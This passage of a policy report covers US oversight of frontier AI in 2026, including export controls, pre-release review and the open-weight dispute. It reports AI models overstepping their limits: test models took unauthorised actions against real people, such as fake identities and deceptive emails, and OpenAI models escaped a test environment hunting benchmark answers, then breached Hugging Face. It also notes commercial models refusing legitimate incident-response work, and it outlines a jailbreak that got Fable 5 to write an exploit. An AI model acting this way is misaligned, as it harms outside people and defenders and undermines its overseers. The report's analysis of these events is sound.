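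| Date in 2026 | Event | Legal force | Who could use the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview | None; the company's own choice | Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Commerce Department directive on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Licence requirement, with criminal and civil penalties | No customers |
| 26 June | Second letter, on Mythos 5 only | Exemption from the licence | Listed American organisations |
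| 26 June | OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 | Government request | About 20 companies |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | Controls lifted the day before | The public |
| 8 July | News that officials have cleared GPT-5.6 | None | The public, once OpenAI launched it |

### The executive order of 2 June

Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, had suggested that spring that the government vet new models "just like an FDA drug". The order that the White House drafted in May was milder, inviting developers to give the government access to their strongest models up to 90 days before release. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

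President Trump was due to sign the draft on 21 May in front of technology executives, but the White House cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, attributes the cancellation to reported phone calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders. They objected publicly that a review would slow American companies in the race with China. Tillipman finds another worry more revealing, that the review would become de facto licensing, a process that is voluntary in law but that developers cannot safely refuse.

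Twelve days later Trump signed Executive Order 14409, with the 90 days cut to 30. The text is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, and it gave officials 60 days to set up the following process:

1. The director of the NSA uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask for a decision while they are still building the model.
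2. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company gets it.
3. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", organisations that receive the model early. The stated aim is to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, such as banks, hospitals and utilities.

One clause provides that nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model. Another, standard in executive orders, provides that the order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

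Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, though press reports often described them as a wait before public release. It also points out that the order doesn't limit how long the partners may have the model to themselves, so a developer could in principle never release a covered model more widely. Few would want to do this, because developers earn money by selling models widely, but the order also doesn't set a point at which the government must end its involvement.

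The choice of the NSA also mattered. Until then, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian office in the Commerce Department, had done the government's testing. It had published its agreements with the leading developers and completed more than 40 assessments. The NSA knows more about hacking, but it also breaks into foreign systems, so it has a use for software flaws that nobody has repaired. Tillipman notes that the Wall Street Journal reported a week after the order that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing test reports while they put the order into effect.

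### How a rule about foreigners shut off a model for everyone

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking). Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only Glasswing partners could use it.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national, anywhere, use either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account of the letter, reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

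The letter covered foreigners inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule. If a company in California shows controlled technology to an engineer who is an Indian citizen on a temporary visa, the law treats that as an export to India. Permanent residents don't count as foreign. The rule was made for technology such as blueprints and source code, which an engineer can learn and take home. A company with secret blueprints also knows who its staff are and can check their passports before showing them the blueprints.

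Anthropic had no reliable way to verify its customers' nationality in real time, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, and the order took effect immediately. Checking individual users would not have been enough either, because many requests come from other companies' software, which calls the model automatically on behalf of staff in several countries. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned business clients that these hidden connections could also count as exports. Anthropic therefore turned off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, including Americans. Export rules on encryption had affected Americans in a similar way in the 1990s.

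Lawyers doubted that the Commerce Department had the power to do this. Under the export rules, a deemed export requires a "release" of the technology, but someone who only asks a model questions never sees its weights or code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that the law did not yet cover it. One of the two provisions Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia, but the letter applied to citizens of every country.

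The department's best argument is probably that access to a model gives away some of the technology, because users can distill it. Anthropic had itself complained about Chinese laboratories distilling its models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the argument weak. The deemed-export rule already excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a patient engineer can work back from it to the source code.

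An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, which restored the customer's access without settling the legal question.

### The jailbreak and the open letter

The government acted because of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards should block. Amazon researchers had found that they could prompt Fable 5 to identify software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. If the safeguards could fail like this, a hostile government might be able to use the abilities that Anthropic had thought too dangerous to sell in April. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions reports that officials feared a China-linked group would do this, but the reports rely on anonymous sources.

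Anthropic thought the finding was trivial. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. When the company later ran the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic also reported that CAISI, part of the department that had imposed the controls, had tested Fable 5's safeguards and thought them extremely strong.

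Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it was losing sales of its best product every day. It had also helped to cause the alarm by arguing that Mythos should be restricted because it could outdo nearly all human hackers, and by admitting that it could not make any model immune to jailbreaks. Still, its claim about the other models is specific enough for anyone with access to them to check, and the government published nothing comparable.

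Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, defended the decision at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. He would neither confirm nor deny a Wall Street Journal report that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had raised the matter with the White House. Amazon's interests were mixed, because it sells Claude to its cloud customers but also makes competing models. Asked about the analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI. He confirmed that the letter had not gone through interagency review and said it did not need to.

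Security specialists mostly took Anthropic's side. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the controls. It had nearly 150 signatures by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories argued that other leading models had the same weakness and that the ban hurt defenders more than attackers. They wrote that taking away the best tools "without a good reason when our adversaries are rapidly advancing is dangerous", as quoted in The Independent's *Cyber security experts warn White House of ‘dangerous’ Anthropic ban* (2026).

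Several signatories ran or had founded security companies, which gain from having the strongest tools. But the government's experience supports the signatories' point about defenders. The NSA's red teams, which test systems by attacking them, reportedly lost Mythos too, because their access came through Project Glasswing.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress wanted to know why officials had not tried something less drastic. On 18 June they sent Lutnick twelve questions, including whether the department had first invited Anthropic to fix the problem, whether it had tested rival models against the same standard, and what would persuade it to restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

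The solution suggests that a lesser measure would have worked. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, and Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic could have made that change without a rule about nationality. The directive therefore does badly on Stigler's cheaper-rule test, unless officials had reason to think an attacker would use the jailbreak within days. They may have had secret intelligence of this, but there was no sign of it in Lutnick's letter.

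Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models, staff to help test them, computing power for joint research and quick reports of serious jailbreaks. The new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and some customers complained that the model had got worse.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had a new model ready while Anthropic's was offline. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked the company to release it first to a small group of approved customers. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed and released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies on 26 June.

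The government approved access to OpenAI's model "customer by customer", according to a memo from Sam Altman that Quartz (2026) quotes. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes a looser procedure, in which OpenAI sent names and officials gave feedback. No statute or regulation covered this process. Officials cleared the model for a broad launch less than two weeks later.

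OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, but its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* argues that this kind of government access should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users and defenders. The company had judged that Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, fell short of "critical", the top level of hacking risk on its own scale. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some parts of an attack but did not put together a working attack by itself.

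OpenAI therefore delayed a model that it considered safe enough to sell, two weeks after the government took its main rival's model off the market. The removal very likely influenced the delay, though nobody outside the company can know how much.

### The framework that nobody published

Officials finished the voluntary framework required by the June order at the start of August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, and that the White House would not disclose what was in the final version. The order classifies the hacking test but not the framework. A White House official said that the administration would not publicise a document merely because it was unclassified. On 4 August the White House went through the framework with the large AI companies, which agreed to it. The framework was still unpublished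 in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers.

What is publicly known about the framework comes mostly from people who attended or heard about the meeting. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but that neither phrase is clearly defined. The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models. Officials from several agencies carry out the review, and they want a model that is nearly ready for launch. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, and the developer's employees may have only limited access to it. Limiting their access could be a useful safeguard, because companies often use a new model internally for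 weeks before anyone outside has examined it.

Nobody has published criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Early access lets a bank or software company find and repair its flaws before its competitors can. The law firm A&O Shearman advised clients to approach the relevant agencies "proactively" to be well placed for selection. This is sensible advice when officials have discretion over the choice, but that discretion favours companies that already have lobbyists in Washington.

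A developer can refuse to take part in the framework but has several reasons not to. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's procedure. The NSA's director can also designate a model as covered without waiting for its developer to apply.

Government contracts may put more pressure on developers than export law does. Tillipman shows how a federal agency can make the review matter without ordering anyone to take part. For example, an agency buying office software could give extra credit to bidders whose AI model has been through the government's review. A software company using a small developer's unreviewed model could then start losing bids and switch to a reviewed one. The small developer would lose a customer even though it never dealt with the government.

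Such preferences tend to become requirements. FedRAMP, the government's security review for cloud services, began as guidance on how agencies should authorise those services. It soon became in practice a condition of selling them to the government, and Congress later wrote it into law. Developers had also seen the government act against a company that refused its terms. In February the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to supply a model without its restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government then told its agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, but a court temporarily blocked both measures.

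Smaller laboratories complained that a few large companies had helped to shape rules that others could not read. They feared that customers would come to prefer "government-approved" closed models, and developers of open-weight models were not sure whether they could submit their models. But exempt developers can release a model without waiting.

It is too early to tell which effect is larger. The large firms had reasons to welcome the order, which Altman wrote "gets the balance right", but they have borne most of the burden so far. They could still gain market share, as Google did after the GDPR, if buyers treat a secret approval as a sign of quality. Tillipman stresses that it isn't one, because the "covered" label means only that a model is dangerous enough to need special handling.

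### What the government allowed itself

On 5 June, three days after the executive order, Trump signed a memorandum on the government's own use of AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required defence and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff "without delay". It gave them 120 days to change their purchasing procedures so that staff would have models as good as those the public could use.

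The memorandum also deals with companies that put conditions on government use. Agencies must make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable a model their missions depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Where the law allows, they must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year. There is a good military reason for some of this, since soldiers should not rely on a system that a supplier can turn off during a battle. But a restriction like the one Anthropic wanted on mass surveillance also lets a supplier prevent use, so the same clause would rule it out.

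Under the memorandum, agencies still may not use AI to censor free speech, build in ideological bias or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance, and commanders remain responsible for what their units do. The limit on surveillance adds little because unlawful surveillance was already prohibited. Agencies may use AI for any surveillance that the law permits, including kinds that were impractical when people had to read the material. The memorandum also replaces the previous administration's rules on AI in national security, and part of the new policy is in a classified annex. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that the document pays only lip service to constitutional rights. In August, Defense One (2026) quoted Tim Kosiba, a senior NSA official, as saying that people would always check that the agency's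 use of AI complied with the law and its own rules.

Together, the two documents give the state the strongest models before the public gets them. Under the June order, officials may have a covered model for a month before even the trusted partners do. Defending government networks is a fair reason for this early access, and the order also tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access. But network defence does not justify exempting the agencies' own use from outside scrutiny, because a model that is dangerous for its ability to break into computers is also dangerous when used by an agency whose job includes doing that.

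### Licensing without safeguards, or a proportionate response

Critics with very different politics describe these events as a licensing system. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, concluded in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the system was involuntary, regardless of the order's wording. His main complaint is that nobody, including, he thinks, the administration, knows what a company must do to get approval. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, is more concerned with favouritism. Before an election, a president could name his own party's national committee as a trusted partner and leave out the other party's. He could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor he had invested in, and nobody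 outside would find out about either decision.

Those examples are hypothetical, and no one has shown that officials approved a customer for political reasons. The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects that the procedure gives outsiders no way to tell whether such an action is legitimate.

In support of the government, Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that testing before release makes most sense for hacking. Testers can check whether a model can exploit a flaw, whereas experts disagree about how to measure its help with a biological weapon. On this view, the order's real weakness is that it is voluntary, so a reckless developer can ignore it.

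Results from outside the United States support the claim about danger. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both of these OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, without human help. The network had no deliberately planted way in, and both models did original security research during the test. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. Eight months earlier, Mythos Preview had become the first model to compromise even the institute's small, weakly defended network.

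The tests were easier than a real attack in some ways, because the institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Testing without safeguards shows what the underlying model can do, which is the right thing to measure if a jailbreak or a thief could remove them. The models' actions also reached beyond the simulations. Nolan reports that in July the institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol during its tests, including fake GitHub identities and deceptive emails. In late August more than 100 companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), though some of those companies sell defences against such attacks.

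The British results give less support to the government's June decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it asked OpenAI to hold back, never compromised the hardest network. When OpenAI did judge a model to be critical, it limited access itself. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly in September but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first. Anthropic had made a similar choice with Mythos Preview in April. Both companies were preparing to go public and had reason to look responsible, so their restraint may not last, and other developers may not share it.

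The danger was therefore real enough to justify testing before release, and the delays were short. Fable 5 was gone for less than three weeks, and GPT-5.6 reached the public within weeks of its preview. A government would deserve more criticism for waiting for a disaster than for costing a company two weeks of sales. Testing doesn't require secret rules, though. The NSA has to keep its test questions confidential or developers will train their models to pass, but it could publish the level of ability that makes a model covered.

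Judged by the questions this report asks of each episode, the 2026 procedure is worse than the encryption controls of the 1990s. Companies could at least read the 40-bit limit in the 1990s, whereas the 2026 threshold was secret. The state also kept its own access, well-connected firms had an advantage in becoming partners, and the order allowed no appeal and had no expiry date. Good results therefore depend on the good judgement of whoever runs the system.

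### The request to pause cryptography research

The government soon became interested in controlling AI research results as well as models. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. The other worked on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither affected any system in use. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is choosing replacements for its older public-key systems and can still reject the weak candidates.

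In early December The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. In a joint statement on 5 December, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

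Some secrecy is reasonable, because replacing a cipher in banks, phones and power stations takes years, and publishing an attack too early would help thieves. But the NSA also reads foreign communications, so it gains if a weakness stays secret and unrepaired. Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, argued that month in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* that researchers should disclose carefully but not slow down, since nobody can assume that a discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

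The professors who sent their papers to the NSA in the 1980s could ignore its advice. OpenAI and Anthropic are in a weaker position, because the director of the agency making the request also decides which of their models the government reviews before release.

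## The dispute over restricting open-weight models, 2025 to 2026

The Commerce Department could take Fable 5 off the market in one evening because the model ran only on computers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. No government can do that to an open-weight model, because once the developer publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy and nobody can recall the copies. In July 2026 a Chinese company released an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones, and officials in Washington began to talk about sanctions and bans.

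### Why a duty to monitor amounts to a ban

The developer of a closed model sets its price, can read users' questions and can close their accounts. People can avoid this by running an open-weight model on their own machines. A hospital can then analyse patient records without sending them elsewhere, and a researcher can examine how the model works inside. By August 2025 developers had shared more than 140,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025).

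The same independence makes misuse hard to stop. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open weights come with "no undo button". Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but that training is stored in the weights, so a user can cheaply retrain the model until it stops refusing. Users sometimes weaken the safeguards by accident while adapting a model, and standard tests often miss the change. Licence terms don't help much. Meta's licence prohibited military use, yet Chinese military researchers allegedly used Llama.

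A law could effectively ban the release of powerful open-weight models without mentioning them, by requiring every developer of a powerful model to watch for misuse, cut off dangerous users and withdraw the model if a regulator orders it. Anthropic could comply, but a company that publishes weights could not, because it doesn't know who has copies. The nationality rule that the Commerce Department imposed on Anthropic in June would also have prevented the release of an open model if applied to one. Liability for what strangers do with modified copies would discourage publication without forbidding it, because the developer can't estimate the cost beforehand or reduce it afterwards.

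Careful drafting can produce rules that open-weight developers are able to follow. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models acknowledges that developers cannot easily monitor open weights, and calls instead for safeguards before release, documentation, and warnings to people who build on the model. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have limited its shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled. Open and closed developers can both meet a duty to test before release, although it is stricter for open ones. Anthropic satisfied the government in June by adding a classifier that runs on its own servers. An open model has to pass without one, because an attacker who downloads the model will leave the classifier out.

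American companies had already become cautious about releasing open models in 2025. OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open language model in five years, partly because it was weaker than GPT-5, which followed two days later. Meta delayed its largest open model and suggested it might keep its most capable future models closed. AI Frontiers described an unspoken consensus that companies would open older models and keep the newest ones closed, but Chinese laboratories had not joined it.

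### Kimi K3 and the accusation of distillation

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight language model to date, and it cost $15 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026). Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions within days because demand exceeded its computing capacity.

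Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July as a 1.56-terabyte file (Willison, 2026). Loading that much into fast memory takes at least six of Nvidia's B300 chips, so few people will run K3 at home. Most users gain indirectly, from competition between the companies that host the model. Seven providers were already offering it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, mostly at Moonshot's own price. The licence requires a hosting business to make a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million a year.

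On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to develop K3. He said Moonshot had built a platform for switching between methods of access to avoid detection, and had used servers in Thailand with restricted Nvidia chips, "likely to train its AI models" (Chiacu 2026). Three people told The Information that Moonshot had trained K3 on Nvidia chips, including advanced Blackwell chips. The government did not publish its evidence for the distillation claim.

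The dates limit what Moonshot could have taken from Fable. The public could use the model for about three days in June and again from 1 July, so Moonshot had at most about eighteen days of access before it released K3. That is enough time to improve the last stages of training but not to build a 2.8-trillion-parameter model. Moonshot may also have learned from older Claude models. Anthropic had earlier accused it and two other Chinese laboratories of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

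Within hours of Kratsios's post, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "open source is not open season on American IP" and raised the possibility of sanctions. He also mentioned the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations that American firms usually need a licence to supply. Schwartz reported in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* that Commerce was formally investigating Chinese firms' access to chips, but that talks about listing Moonshot were preliminary.

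Neither measure would have stopped Americans from using K3. Stout (2026) explains in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that the Entity List restricts what Americans send to a company but doesn't stop them from downloading a file it has published. Freely published software is also generally outside the export rules. A president who tried to ban the file with emergency economic powers would run into the statute's exemption for informational materials, which courts relied on when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Banning government purchases of the model, or services that host it, would be more likely to survive in court.

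Stout also points out that the alleged wrongs were fraud and chip smuggling, both of which Moonshot could have committed while keeping K3 closed. The company whose model is being copied is best placed to catch distillation because it sees the accounts, payments and patterns of questions. Stout worries that restricting open models would protect American laboratories from the consequences of their own weak security.

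### The letter of 24 July

American companies answered the talk of restrictions with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories argued that open weights let small firms and universities build on advanced models, keep prices down and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They accepted that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates a small number of points of failure. They also defended distillation as a common technique but accepted that unlawful copying of closed models called for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks".

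Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir were among the first to sign the letter, on Friday 24 July. Google and OpenAI, which mostly sell closed models, joined over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. OpenAI's signature was a surprise because, two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. More than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August.

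Anthropic was the only leading American laboratory that refused. David Sacks and others accused it of using safety to protect its business, Axios reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. On 27 July Amodei replied in a statement published by Anthropic that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wrote that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would shield American AI companies from competition but would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

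Amodei asked for three other measures: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, deterring large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He thought the letter's signatories were wrong to assume that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He wanted tests to settle that question, and thought they would have to be global to work.

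### The exemption for American open models

The voluntary framework that White House staff showed AI companies on 4 August exempted open-weight models. According to Axios' *Scoop*, it covers only closed models and states that it does not restrict open models once they are released. Hess (2026) writes in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the exemption applies to models made by American companies.

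Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had met Trump, Bessent and Commerce Secretary Lutnick the week before. The timing suggests that lobbying helped, but officials also had their own reason for the exemption. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) note in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that open models did not yet match the top American ones. A review aimed at the strongest models would therefore have caught few of them.

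The exemption makes less sense if an open American model reaches the frontier. Its developer could skip the review expected of an equally dangerous closed model and publish weights that nobody can withdraw. Officials seem to have noticed this. They told companies at the 4 August meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. On 13 August PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a report in *Wired* that open models would come under the framework once they had frontier-level capabilities.

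Developers of open models had little chance to comment on the change. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported in September that officials had largely left them out of the preview, and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the document published. Because the framework stayed secret, outsiders could not check whether officials had narrowed the exemption.

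Accusations of distillation widened on 8 September, when three American security agencies named six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*. In November, Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* quoted an American official who thought distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

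### What each party stood to gain

Axios observed that a company's business model helps predict its position on open weights. This holds for most of the parties, and the exceptions are informative.

| Party | Main commercial interest | Stated reason | What doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Sells chips to anyone who runs a model | Open models strengthen defence | Little; Amodei's chip controls would also cost it sales |
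| Microsoft and Amazon | Rent out the computers that run models | Customers should control their data and avoid lock-in | Both also sell other companies' closed models |
| OpenAI and Google | Sell access to closed models | Wider access; OpenAI adds a national framework | They signed a letter that favours cheaper competitors |
| Anthropic | Sells access to closed models | Dangerous models need testing, open or closed | It opposes a ban that would protect it |
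| Start-ups, including Hugging Face | Build on open models, or host them | Competition and research | Little |
| Moonshot | Sells subscriptions and licences to large hosts | Frontier-level AI that anyone can download | Its licence restricts large competitors |

OpenAI gave up less by signing than the table suggests. The letter opposes "premature" restrictions, which leaves room for later ones, and its passage on unlawful copying covers OpenAI's complaint about Chinese laboratories. Investors in the upcoming share sales of OpenAI and Anthropic would not welcome a free substitute for either company's main product.

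The charge that Anthropic wanted a ban is weak, because Amodei publicly rejected one and explained why it would not work. The broader charge of self-interest is stronger. Two of Amodei's three measures, on chips and distillation, would hold back Anthropic's competitors. Advocates of open models also fear that treating distillation as theft would deter developers who built their models independently. The third measure, testing, would burden Anthropic as well. Amodei also welcomed proposals to fully exempt less capable models built by start-ups and universities, as one would expect from a company that fears the danger more than the competition.

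### Hugging Face and the model that would not refuse

Supporters of open weights had a new example that July. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, discovered that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had used a Chinese open model to detect the attack and understand its scope, though early reports had described the company as fighting back with the model.

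Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a narrower role for the model. The company's own monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, detected the break-in. Staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions with leading commercial models. The log was full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked the work because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Hugging Face then ran the analysis on its own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The analysis took hours instead of days and did not send any stolen passwords outside the company.

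Two later disclosures complicate the lesson. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the models that refused much of the work were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The attackers were OpenAI's models, which had escaped from a closed test environment while looking for the answers to a hacking benchmark. So a closed laboratory caused the most notable AI break-in of the summer, and nobody had released the weights of the strongest model involved.

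The Hugging Face incident is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model they control. It is not evidence that the model has to be unrestricted for everyone, since a laboratory could give verified security teams a version with fewer safeguards, as Anthropic does with Mythos. But Hugging Face needed help during an attack and had no time to apply for access. Although the company makes its money from open models, it wrote that the incident was not an argument against safeguards on hosted ones.

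### The case for limits and the case against

The case for restricting open models starts from how quickly they catch up with closed ones. In 2024 Epoch AI put them 5 to 22 months behind the best closed models, depending on the task. Moonshot presented K3 as approaching Fable 5, then five weeks old, while sceptics rated it about equal to the best public models of early 2026, which would put it roughly half a year behind. The gap may differ by country. In December Amazon released the weights of Ergo. It passed 65 per cent of the tasks on Amazon's coding test, compared with 85 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests.

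If the half-year gap holds, people will be able to download a model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra by about the middle of 2027. Nobody could limit who uses that model's strongest hacking abilities, as OpenAI does with Astra's. The delay would give defenders months to repair their systems, but Amodei worries more about biology, where months may not be enough. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, whereas making and distributing a vaccine takes years even with heavy government spending.

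Opponents reply that limits on American developers would not remove the danger, because the most capable open models are Chinese and already on thousands of computers. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* adds that restricting one model doesn't contain its abilities. Within weeks of Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle reported comparable results with older open models working in parallel on the same software. But the firms knew which software to search, and Mythos's clear lead was in exploiting flaws rather than finding them.

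There is little evidence of misuse. R Street mentions hackers on Russian-language platforms discussing how to strip GLM-5.2's safety controls, which is evidence of interest but not of an attack. Özcan and colleagues accepted in 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but warned against treating this as proof of safety. The warning is fair, because a company can detect criminals using its hosted model, but nobody sees what they do with a downloaded one. One would therefore expect few recorded cases of misuse whether or not open models are fairly safe.

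The reply about Chinese models works against a ban but not against testing a new American model, which could be the first open model to reach a dangerous level of capability. The two sides disagree less about testing than the dispute over the letter suggested. AI Frontiers, which opposes restricting open models, would accept a rule requiring developers to get an outside evaluation before release and to explain in writing their decision to publish.

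After a worrying result, Özcan and colleagues want developers to open a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be managed, so uncertainty counts against release. AI Frontiers wants release to be the default unless officials can show an unacceptable risk that no cheaper measure would reduce. Such evidence is much harder to get for biological weapons than for hacking, so who bears the burden of proof would often decide whether the public gets a model that raises biological concerns.

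## Bills to test, license or pace frontier AI developers, 2026

In July, Amodei refused to sign the open-weights letter and asked instead for compulsory safety tests of every sufficiently capable model. Anthropic had been promoting a federal law along those lines since June. By early December several versions were circulating, but Congress had passed none. Each would replace that summer's unpublished review procedure with written rules. But Anthropic, one of the few companies that would have to follow those rules, wrote much of the detail.

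### The June framework

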